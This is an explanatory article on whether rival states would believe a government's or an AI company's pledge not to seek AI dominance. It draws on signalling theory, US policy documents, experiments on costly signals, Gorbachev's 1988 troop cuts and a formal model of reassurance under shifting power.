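# Renouncing AI dominance: which pledges of restraint would rival states believe?

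## What renouncing AI dominance means

A renunciation of AI dominance is a public declaration by a government or an AI company that it does not seek overwhelming superiority in artificial intelligence, or will not exploit such superiority if it gains it. A government's renunciation is part of what diplomats call declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about how it will or will not use its power, as distinct from what it builds and plans. The best-known example is a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise has an obvious weakness, because it does not change what the missiles can do.

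AI dominance, in the strict sense, is a lead in AI large enough for one state to impose its will on others. Officials often use the phrase more loosely to mean being ahead, or selling the most chips and software, which causes a good deal of confusion.

The strict sense matters because several companies are openly trying to build machines that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They expect it to matter militarily mainly by speeding up every later military invention, and they distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could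 also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every hidden submarine and mobile launcher.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, prefer the term decisive strategic advantage: a lead that lets one state get its way in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that anyone knows whether this is possible. The leading state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to below the level of disaster, which is hard against a nuclear power. The most sceptical view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and, if missile defence ever became perfect, smuggle bombs in by other routes.

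Fearon may well be right, but the danger arises before anyone knows whether he is. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about the technology than on what it can do. Leaders who expect a rival to become unstoppable may consider preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop the rival from gaining the advantage later. (A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, aims to strike before an enemy who is about to attack.) Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centres, power lines and researchers, and many of the methods would be hard to trace. As a nuclear precedent, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They draw on such cases to develop a doctrine of deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage. Mueller is more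 cautious about China's motives today, since its leaders might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then copy it. In that case, an attack would only delay the advances China hoped to copy.

### The security dilemma

Suppose neither of two rival governments wants to dominate anyone. Officials in country A train a model to find flaws in software so they can repair their power grid before criminals break into it. The same model can find flaws in country B's grid. Officials in B can see the data centre going up but not what A's cabinet intends, so they build a larger model of their own. A's officials, knowing their own motives were innocent, take B's build-up as a sign of hostility and speed up in turn. Every step was defensive, yet both countries are now more exposed than before. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own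 safety frighten another.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that no authority stands above states, so each builds up its strength to protect itself, and the competition can continue even if no state wants dominance. This is an assumption about motives that B's officials have no means of checking. If A's leaders do want to dominate, B's alarm is correct and there is no misunderstanding to clear up. B has to choose a policy without knowing which situation it is in. If B believed a renunciation by A, that could stop the spiral if the renunciation were honest, but it would be a disaster for B if it were not.

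Some precautions don't feed the spiral. Mueller points out that most ways of protecting one's own AI industry, such as spare capacity, add little offensive power. But a government that means to deter sabotage by threatening retaliation needs forces that can attack well. AI makes it harder than usual to tell which precautions are threatening. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that its civilian and military uses are deeply intertwined and often work identically. An outsider looking at the building where A trains its model would learn little about which use A intends.

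### Four things a state can renounce

A government that disclaims AI dominance could be promising any of four things.

| Pledge | What the government gives up | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build superintelligence | The technology itself | Build weaker AI and use it as it likes |
| Not to sprint first | An all-out dash that no rival has provoked | Develop AI at an ordinary pace, and sprint if a rival does |
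| Not to use a lead against others | Coercion or conquest with the help of AI | Build anything, as fast as it can |
| Not to keep the gains to itself | Sole enjoyment of the wealth and knowledge that AI brings | Stay ahead, including in weapons |

Patell and Guest define restraint narrowly to avoid confusing it with related policies. They mean a state's decision not to threaten the survival of other states, even when its AI systems would make that easy. They treat refusing to build superintelligence as a separate policy, as they do deliberately keeping the AI capabilities of rival states in balance.

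Promising not to sprint first differs in practice from promising not to use a lead against others. Suppose a government has made both promises, and in the third year its intelligence service wrongly reports that a rival has begun a crash programme. The government diverts half of the country's AI chips to a single project, reaches superintelligence alone, and then threatens nobody. It has broken only the first promise. But in the third year foreigners could see only the sprint, and a rival considering sabotage would have had to decide then, before anyone could know whether the government would keep the second.

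Conversely, a government could keep a promise not to build superintelligence and still black out a neighbour's cities with a specialised cyberweapon. It could also give cheap medicines and better crop varieties to half the world while keeping every military advantage that its AI had brought, which would leave the recipients no safer from attack.

### The language of dominance in Washington

Renouncing AI dominance is an issue partly because the United States has made dominance its written policy. Section 2 of *Executive Order 14179*, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2025, makes it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the stated purposes of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Section 3 defines artificial intelligence by reference to existing law, but the order does not define dominance. Its title and opening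 section use "leadership" as if the two words meant much the same.

The order called for an action plan, which the administration released in July 2025. Its first sentence, in the text annotated by CNAS, a Washington think tank (*America's AI Action Plan*, 2025), places the United States in a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan uses "dominance" in the loose sense, closer to market share than to conquest. Its argument is largely commercial: whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic benefits, along with military ones. Much of the plan concerns regulation, electricity, worker training and exports.

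Trump's own preamble is harder to read so mildly. The Harvard Kennedy School quotes him on technologies that could "reshape the global balance of power" and on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A foreign planner who reads both passages can't safely rely on the commercial one alone. The wording may also hurt relations with allies. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, when some of them already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

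Then, late in 2025, the administration appeared to renounce dominance. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) states that the country "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" and must prevent other states from achieving it. Yet the administration also says in the strategy that it wants American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward", and it presents investment in new technologies as a way to ensure "military dominance for future generations". On 11 December, a week after the strategy came out, Trump signed an order against burdensome state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It repeats the policy of "global AI dominance" and describes a race "with adversaries for supremacy".

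These texts do not strictly contradict one another, because a government can disclaim any wish to run the world and still want its companies to lead in AI. But if AI dominance has its strict meaning, the administration was pursuing the means to run the world while disclaiming any wish to do so. The December order was also meant to stop American states from each regulating AI in their own way, so foreign governments reading it have to guess how much of its language was for a domestic audience.

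Readers of the strategy disagreed. Analysts at Brookings, another Washington think tank, connected the rejection of global domination with a more conciliatory tone towards rivals. In *U.S. National Security Strategy 2025*, an article for the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Berletic (2025) dismissed the whole strategy as a repackaged pursuit of primacy and asked how the United States could remain the world's strongest and richest country without holding China back. Berletic is a former US Marine and an independent commentator, so his article is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think. Ministry statements are better evidence, at least of China's public position. When American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and said that Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according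 to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Trump put the competitive view bluntly on 13 September 2026, eleven days before a planned meeting with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. A reporter in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China, and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He allowed that the government could put up some guardrails. He did not explain what winning would mean or what would happen to the country that lost.

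### Who can make the pledge

The reporter's question followed an essay that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had published the day before. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, but he also warned against a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. ABC News reported that on 14 September a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, asked about the essay, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Within three days, Amodei had proposed restraint, his president had played down the need for it, and China's foreign ministry had responded to the essay.

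Amodei cannot commit the United States to anything. Under the *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office, while other officials need authority to do so in their particular field. Whether even a president's declaration creates a legal duty depends on its content, the circumstances and how other states react. Saying "We do not seek dominance" at a press conference would probably be too vague to create one.

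A legislature can ban a kind of AI project or refuse to fund it. The government must then obey that law at home, though a later majority can repeal it. A company can bind only itself, and its pledge may not survive a change of owner.

Foreign governments may not separate these speakers as clearly as lawyers do. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon buys AI from private firms, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, through awards with a ceiling of $200 million, and that rivals may imagine closer ties than exist. They cite research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival who thinks this way will discount a president's promise if the companies keep racing, and may discount a company's promise because the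 state could take over its work.

### What a rival would learn

Patell and Guest list three things a rival government may be unsure about: whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, whether the other side is on course to get one, and whether the other side would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If an American president or a Chinese leader declared that his country would never use AI to dominate another, the declaration would address only the third, which concerns intentions. A promise not to build superintelligence, or not to sprint towards it, would address the second. The rival does not need certainty on any of these points. Somewhat more confidence that it will survive might be enough to keep its leaders from ordering an attack.

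A government bent on domination has every reason to make the same declaration, since it needs years without interference to finish the work. Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely, so a rival learns little from it. A costly signal is an act or statement that would require an insincere government to give up more than it is willing to. Mueller's rule of thumb, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is that actions outweigh words when the two diverge, and that foreign audiences can nearly always find something to confirm what they already suspect. For any of the four pledges, then, the rival has to ask what an insincere government would give up by making it, and what outsiders could observe while there was still time to respond.

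## What makes a promise of restraint believable

The theory of signalling began with job applicants, whose ability employers can't see directly. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers can still learn something from a degree if able people find it easier to earn than others do, even if the course taught nothing useful. Scholars of international politics later applied this argument to states. In their models, each state has a type, either restrained or aggressive, which it knows but its rival does not. A signal is anything the state says or does that could help the rival guess its type.

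### When cheap talk works

A rival learns nothing from a bare promise not to dominate it, since a state would make that promise whether or not it meant to keep it. But a rival can learn something from other statements that are just as easy to make. If a state has two disputes with a rival and admits that it cares much less about one of them, it has probably given up its chance of concessions there, so the rival has reason to think it is serious about the other. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives an example from the 1960s, when the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia and so made its commitment to Berlin more believable. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes other ways diplomats' words can inform. Anne Sartori, for instance, argued that states hesitate to bluff because they need a reputation for honest bargaining.

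Sartori's argument assumes that the state will need others to believe it again. A government that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI might not care.

### A price between 4 and 10

If rivals doubt a state's words, it can persuade them by giving up something it values. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a restrained state and 4 to an aggressive one, in whatever units their leaders use to weigh money, safety and power. The aggressive state gains less because it plans to attack soon, which will end the trust and the trade that came with it. Now suppose the state sends a signal that requires the same sacrifice from either type.

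| Cost of the signal | Net gain if restrained | Net gain if aggressive | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Nothing, because both types send it |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | The state's type, because only a restrained state sends it |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | Nothing, because neither type sends it |

Any signal cost between 4 and 10 separates restrained states from unrestrained ones. A rival that initially thought a state had an even chance of being restrained would become certain that it was after seeing it send a signal with a cost of 6.

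Real rivals are never that certain, partly because they don't know the numbers. Suppose the rival suspects that one in four aggressive governments values trust at 8 instead of 4. Such a government would also accept a loss of 6 to send the signal. If half of 200 possible governments are restrained, all 100 of those and 25 of the aggressive ones would now send it, so the rival should put the chance of restraint at 100 in 125, or 80 per cent. Whether that is enough to call off an attack depends on how bad a wrong guess would be.

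In the example, the state that really is restrained gives up 6 to prove it. It would prefer to give up just over 4, but if it misjudges and gives up only 3, it loses that amount without proving its restraint.

A sacrifice that hurts both kinds of state equally makes a promise believable only if trust is worth less to an aggressive state than to a restrained one. That condition fails if trust gives the aggressive state time to build something overwhelming. If trust were worth 15 to the aggressive state, that state would match any sacrifice the restrained state could bear. The restrained state would then need a signal that hurts an aggressive state more than a restrained one. Scrapping invasion equipment, for example, might be a loss of 3 for a state with no plans to invade and 20 for a state with such plans.

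### Four ways of paying

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can back their words with costs. The first, tying hands, means creating a cost for breaking a promise later. A president might vow on television to defend a foreign city, knowing that voters will be angry if the army then stays at home. The political damage from breaking such a public commitment is called an audience cost. The second, sinking costs, means spending resources up front that the state cannot recover whatever it does later. Fearon's example is the expense of mobilising troops.

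In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders who use either method never bluff. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged a puzzle, since the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to work in every real case.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that Fearon's two methods differ in two ways. A state incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does next, but incurs the cost of tied hands later and only if it breaks its word. Combining these properties differently gives two more types of cost, which Quek calls installment costs and reducible costs.

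| | The state pays whatever it does | The price depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: building a military base in an ally's country | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which make a later war less deadly |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost: guarding and running the base every year | Tied hands: a public vow that voters will punish the leader for breaking |

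Installment costs, which a government pays over time, can be large. Quek estimates that a NATO base holding American nuclear weapons costs about $260 million a year to maintain, compared with a one-time cost of $384 million for special storage facilities. But installments are easier to escape than sunk costs because the government can stop paying them. An observer who suspects it will stop will discount the signal unless something else binds the government to continue.

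Reducible costs explain some signals that look too minor to impress anyone. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also said that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence then reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Quek lists this among the key reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received just before he proposed a settlement. Both measures made a war less painful for the United States, and so made it easier to believe that Kennedy would fight one, even though neither would have helped win a battle.

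A government can make a promise of peace more believable by retooling a tank factory to make tractors. It pays for the work up front and earns the money back only if it keeps needing tractors more than tanks.

### Quek's experiments

To see how people respond to each kind of cost, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek assigned each person at random to one of the four mechanisms and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. The participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

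| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The ratings in the "no cost" column differ from scenario to scenario, so the wording of each scenario probably affected the answers.

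With sunk costs and tied hands, a high cost made the threat more believable, but a low cost was no better than none. The low-cost ratings were slightly lower than the no-cost ones, though the difference could easily be chance. Fearon had suspected something similar, since a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a bigger one. Installments had a weaker effect, and the difference between no cost and high cost was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both the low and high levels.

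The results are weak evidence about promises of restraint, because Quek tested threats and told the participants exactly what the signal had cost. A foreign ministry has to estimate that cost. In an earlier experiment using a signalling game, Quek found that determined players were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, their opponents were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it.

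### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Reassurance means convincing a rival that one's intentions are not hostile. Yoder argues that this is considerably harder than making a believable threat. A state that truly intends to fight for a disputed island loses nothing by vowing to do so, since it will keep the vow, and any warships it buys will be useful in the fight. But a state that disbands part of its navy to reassure a neighbour is weaker against everyone, including third countries that never made any promise.

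Yoder goes through the best-known ways for a state to show military restraint: cutting its forces, declining an easy chance to expand, signing arms control agreements and avoiding weapons suited to attack. Under common conditions, each makes an honest state less secure, so honest governments hesitate and may send only weak signals that a dishonest government would also be willing to send. In the example, this loss of security pushes the amount an honest government gives up by signaling towards 10, and for a government that faces other enemies it may exceed 10.

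Rising powers also have trouble making promises of restraint believable, because a state that is growing stronger has good reason to behave well for now, whatever it wants in the end. Bad behaviour would provoke others to hold it back. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which cooperated with institutions led by the United States. Some American observers pointed out that a China with hostile aims would have done the same. Growth makes threats more believable, however, because a rising state that is willing to fight today will probably be even more willing when it is stronger.

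The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more hopeful. In Kydd's theory of trust, a trustworthy state will run bigger risks for mutual cooperation than an untrustworthy one, so it can choose a gesture that an untrustworthy state would find too dangerous. Rivals can also start small, signing a trade treaty before a security treaty. Kydd wrote that suitable signals "will always be available". If reassurance fails, it is natural to conclude that at least one side was not trustworthy.

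That conclusion seems too strong. Yoder objects that Kydd's model leaves out steady shifts in power, and that a state may be sincere about trade while wanting its neighbour's territory. But Yoder doesn't rule out reassurance. Formal models suggest that even when power is shifting, signals can carry enough information to prevent a full preventive war between states with compatible aims, though not enough to stop them from hedging against each other. The worried state can help by keeping up limited opposition whatever the rising state does. This reduces the reward for pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence.

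Some promises of restraint fail because of how the receiving state interprets them. Robert Jervis, an influential scholar of misperception, argued that leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. In a passage that Yoder quotes, he also noted that a state may act against another's interests without generally seeking to harm it. China's push for control of the South China Sea might reflect a desire for natural resources, military power, control over shipping or national pride. The United States has much more to fear from some of these motives than from others, but they could all lead to the same patrols. China would have an incentive to claim the motive that worried Washington least, whether or not it was the real one. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunion of ethnic Germans.

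### Do voters punish a broken assurance?

Tying a government's hands would be an attractive solution, because the government is penalized only if it breaks its promise. But somebody has to impose the penalty. Voters may dislike a leader who threatens and then backs down. It is less clear that they would mind one who promised to leave a rival alone and then attacked it.

Researchers have tested whether voters punish broken promises of restraint by describing an imaginary president who pledges to stay out of a conflict and then sends in troops. Jack Levy and colleagues, in 2015, and Quek, in 2017, found that Americans disapproved of the broken pledge. When Takei and Paolino repeated the Levy experiment in 2023, they could not reproduce the penalty. Yoder, reviewing this research, concludes that these penalties, known as audience costs, are weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent.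 Hawkish voters are common, and they have little reason to punish a leader for being too tough on an adversary.

These experiments also involve a short crisis in which one leader makes one decision, whereas a renunciation of AI dominance would have to survive several changes of government. Fearon doubted that leaders could make binding commitments that far ahead, because the political penalty for breaking a promise falls on the person who made it. Even for threats, there is little historical evidence that audience costs matter. Quek cites a study by Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen crises between great powers, which found little sign that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

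Even if voters would punish a leader for breaking the promise, the rival has to know that they would. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) point out in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* that people in the target country may not recognise the punishment a foreign leader would face at home, in which case it can't work as a signal.

Allies are another possible audience, since they might conclude that a government that breaks its word to a rival could break its word to them. Yoder thinks this matters only if the allies are important, object to the change of policy and could realistically leave. An ally that depends on the government for its defence may object but stay.

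### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, sent an unusually strong signal of reassurance by promising deep military cuts without asking for anything in return. The *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (1988) announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband by 1991. Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks, along with landing units and units equipped to cross rivers under attack.

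The choice of units mattered because an army planning to drive west across Germany badly needs assault bridges, while one that intends to stay where it is has little use for them. Cutting them should therefore have hurt an aggressive Soviet Union more than a restrained one.

Gorbachev also took a risk at home. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) uses Soviet records to show how he got the decision through. He worked out the numbers with a small circle of advisers and kept them from the full Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, because he expected opposition there and in the army. One adviser warned him that many officers would need early retirement and temporary housing. Savranskaya and Blanton link the resulting anger to the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

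American intelligence had not expected a unilateral cut. In an estimate from November 1988, analysts judged that Moscow would prefer to negotiate cuts on both sides. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, was testifying to senators as Gorbachev spoke. He told them that if his analysts had predicted a week earlier that Gorbachev would cut 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy".

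President Ronald Reagan liked what he heard, but he had already come to trust Gorbachev over four summits. Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, was harder to convince. He met Gorbachev with Reagan on the day of the speech and said that he would need a little time to review the issues. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, was openly suspicious. In January 1989 he said that Gorbachev was interested in "making trouble within the Western alliance" and had decided that a peace offensive would achieve this better than bluster. In May, Bush told an audience in Texas that a new relationship had to be earned, "because promises are never enough".

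Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and found that American policymakers correctly understood Gorbachev's message in 1988. They knew that the cuts were large and that he was risking his own position. But the cuts alone did not change their assessment of Soviet intentions, for understandable reasons.

One reason was the Soviet economy. In an intelligence estimate of April 1989, analysts disagreed about Gorbachev's aims. Some thought he had fundamentally changed how his country defined its interests. Others believed he mainly needed breathing space, and saw a serious risk that Moscow would return to its old ways once the economy had recovered. If so, an aggressive Soviet Union had given up little by making the cuts, because it could no longer afford the army anyway. The savings made Gorbachev likely to go through with the cuts, but they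 also made the cuts weaker evidence of his aims.

Officials also worried that Gorbachev might not last. In Bowen's theory, foreign leaders believe a reassurance when its sender has clearly put his own job at risk. Gorbachev's risk was so great that Bush and Scowcroft feared hardliners would remove him and reverse his policies. They could therefore believe that Gorbachev was restrained without believing that the Soviet state was.

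The Soviet Union was still dangerous. In October, the National Intelligence Council (1989), in *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, confirmed that the withdrawals were going ahead as promised and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, but those forces would still outnumber NATO's. A month earlier, Bush had in effect asked for a more costly signal when he approved a directive calling for changes in the Soviet military "which can only be reversed at great cost, economically and politically".

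According to Bowen, Bush began to revise his view only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a year after the speech. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen and the Soviet army had not intervened, so nobody can say how long the troop cuts alone would have taken to persuade him. Savranskaya and Blanton blame the sceptics for a lost year in which the two sides could have reduced their nuclear arsenals. The Soviet documents support their view that Gorbachev was sincere, but Scowcroft could not read them in 1989. The attempted coup two years later also suggests that the worry about Gorbachev's survival was reasonable.

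An earlier Soviet cut had even less effect. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the armed forces to about 2.4 million. Bowen found that President Eisenhower's advisers largely accepted the figure, but they also noticed that Khrushchev was relying more on missiles, and they kept worrying about those. Khrushchev had offered to give up a kind of military power he thought was becoming outdated.

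### Signals about AI

In 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four categories to AI in a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A government could tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. It could sink costs in testing facilities, or accept installment costs by agreeing to keep accounting for the AI chips in its data centres. Their examples of reducible costs included research into interpretable models, whose workings people can understand.

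They advised officials to plan signals as part of a wider strategy and to consider which channels to use as well as what to reveal. They also wanted governments to rehearse signalling in tabletop exercises and discuss it with competitors, so that each side would learn what the other considered costly. They warned that companies and governments may count costs differently, and that a statement from one can undercut the other's. Information that reassures a rival may also compromise security or privacy.

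The proposed signals are sensible ways to avoid misunderstandings, but several would do little to distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. A government that hoped to dominate its rivals with AI would want models it could understand and control, so it would pay for interpretability research and testing facilities anyway. Chip accounting is more promising because a state with a secret project would have to hide its chips or give up the project, while a state without one would lose mainly some privacy. Even then, a rival could rely on the signal only as far as it could check that the count was complete.

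## Why a decisive lead makes the promise harder to believe

A government that opens its data centres to foreign inspectors today still needs other countries' trade and has reason to fear their weapons. Its promise not to dominate them would be tested later, when it might no longer need that trade or have reason to fear those weapons. Patell and Guest argue that this delay weakens most of the signals that work in ordinary diplomacy. They write about a United States that is close to a decisive strategic advantage and wants to reassure its rivals, but the same reasoning would apply to a Chinese lead.

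Part of the difficulty has been called the power shift problem. A penalty large enough to restrain a government now may look trivial once that government is far more powerful. Suppose a government agrees to forfeit a sum equal to a tenth of its current national income if it ever attacks a rival. If AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the same sum is only a hundredth of its income. Past good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence, because a state that behaved well while others could hurt it has not shown how it would behave when they can't.

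Penalties that depend on foreigners lose the most force, because a state with a decisive lead may have little need for anyone's cooperation. Patell and Guest think leaders would still lose something by breaking a promise, since they might rather run an admired and prosperous country than a tyrannical empire. They doubt this would be enough to make a promise believable.

The type shift problem is that a state that is restrained when it makes the promise may not stay that way. Standard signalling models assume it will, but real governments lose elections, and leaders change their aims in office. Patell and Guest expect this to worry rivals more than usual in the case of AI, because no official has ever held so much power and rivals therefore have no record of how one would use it. Rival leaders may assume that absolute power will corrupt whoever holds it.

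### Power that shifts too fast

The first of these problems is much older than AI. Many theorists have explained war by each side's uncertainty about how strong or determined the other is. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that states can also go to war when they know everything about each other, if power is shifting quickly and neither can bind itself to a future bargain.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy 20 of the 100. By fighting now, either side can expect half of the remaining 80, which is 40. Now suppose that one state's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent next year. It could then expect 64 from fighting, so it could demand 64 and leave the other state with 36. The declining state does better to fight this year, when it can expect 40. The rising state may sincerely offer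 to take less, but nothing would hold it to the offer once it was stronger. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 70 per cent, it could demand 56, and the declining state would keep 44 and stay at peace.

For states that care about the long run, Powell's condition for war is *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *D* is the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points meets this condition. The same rise spread over many years need not lead to war, which is one reason it matters whether an AI lead would build up gradually, as some analysts expect.

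The condition is reassuring for nuclear powers as long as war would destroy at least half of the prize, because no shift in power is then large enough to justify fighting. If war would destroy half of a prize worth 100, even a state that was certain to win next year would gain only 50 by fighting, so it would accept 50 in a settlement. Its rival would keep the other 50, compared with an expected 25 from fighting now. But the rival keeps that half only because war would still destroy much of what the winner could gain. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to win almost without risk, and could then demand nearly everything.

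A state with a decisive lead might be almost certain to achieve its aims against any opponent and still suffer heavy losses, such as a few cities destroyed by surviving missiles. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney uses the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" only for a lead that makes victory certain with small losses. A government that had only the first kind of lead would still have a reason to leave its rivals alone, whatever it had promised them.

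### The model

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's signalling model, in which a state tries to show that it will fight, to a state that is trying to show that it won't. State A is ahead in AI, and state B is its rival. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, while B has only an estimate. The game has three steps:

1. A chooses how large a signal of restraint to send.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game, and A never gets its lead.
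3. If B holds back, A gains a decisive lead and decides whether to use it to dominate B.

In this invented example, each side loses 10 if there is a war, and B loses 100 if A dominates it. An aggressive A gains 50 from dominating B, while a restrained A gains nothing from it.

| Outcome, before counting the signal | A, if restrained | A, if aggressive | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
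| A gains the lead and leaves B alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gains the lead and dominates B | 0 | 50 | −100 |

If nothing backs A's promise, B must choose between a certain loss of 10 and a risk of losing 100. It holds back only if it thinks there is at most a 10 per cent chance that A is aggressive, and few governments have ever trusted a rival that much.

A sunk cost, which A bears whatever happens later, does not make its promise more believable, because an aggressive A has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained A does, the reverse of ordinary signalling. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid an attack, since it would lose 10 if attacked. An aggressive A would accept up to 60, since it would avoid the same loss and also get its chance to win 50. Any sunk cost high enough to put off the aggressive state would therefore put off the restrained one first. Installment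 costs fail for the same reason, since A also bears them whether or not it keeps its word.

Tying hands can work, because A is penalized only if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest show that the promise holds only if the penalty, *m*, is at least as large as the value of dominance to an aggressive state, *V*<sub>D</sub>. If *V*<sub>D</sub> is 50 and the penalty is 30, an aggressive A would still gain 20 by dominating B, so B would be as worried as before. With a penalty of 50 or more, even an aggressive A would gain nothing by dominating B, so B would not need to know whether A was aggressive. B could not learn this from the promise, because both types would make it.

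The result is all-or-nothing partly because the model has only one kind of aggressive state. If half of all aggressive governments valued dominance at 20 and the rest at 50, a penalty of 30 would deter the first half. B would then need to think restraint only 80 per cent likely. A modest penalty might therefore be worth having, even though it would not stop the most ambitious leaders.

The same threshold applies to reducible costs, such as a deposit of 50 that A hands over and recovers by behaving well. B would then not have to rely on A's voters to punish a broken promise. But the deposit would work only if it kept its value in a much richer world and A could not seize it back. Patell and Guest also consider a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make domination impossible instead of expensive.

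### When the two types part company

In one case, only a restrained state would make the promise. Suppose an aggressive A also fears that B might catch up and become dangerous if A leaves its lead unused. Patell and Guest call A's loss from this risk *r*. If *r* is at least 10 and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 60, the aggressive state can do no better than refuse. Making the promise and breaking it would leave it with at most 50 − 60, or −10, and keeping the promise would leave it with −10 or worse. Refusing would bring an attack now, which would also leave it with −10.

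A state that would rather fight a great power than give up its chance to dominate must be very frightened or very reckless. In this case, B learns A's true aims but attacks if they are bad. Powell's account of the 1930s is somewhat similar, in that Britain became surer of Hitler's ambitions after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and grew less willing to accommodate him as it learned more.

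A milder fear of leaving the lead unused would not separate the types, but it would increase the penalty needed to make an aggressive A keep its promise. If *r* were 5, an aggressive A would make the promise, and the penalty would have to be 55.

### When leaders change

To model the type shift problem, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained state has some chance of turning aggressive before the lead arrives. B holds back only if that chance is at most the cost of war divided by the cost of being dominated, a ratio of 10 per cent in the illustration. B might be certain that A's present government is restrained, but think each change of government has a 5 per cent chance of bringing in an aggressive one. If B expects two changes before the lead arrives, the total risk is just under 10 per cent and it holds back. If it expects three, the risk is about 14 per cent and it attacks.

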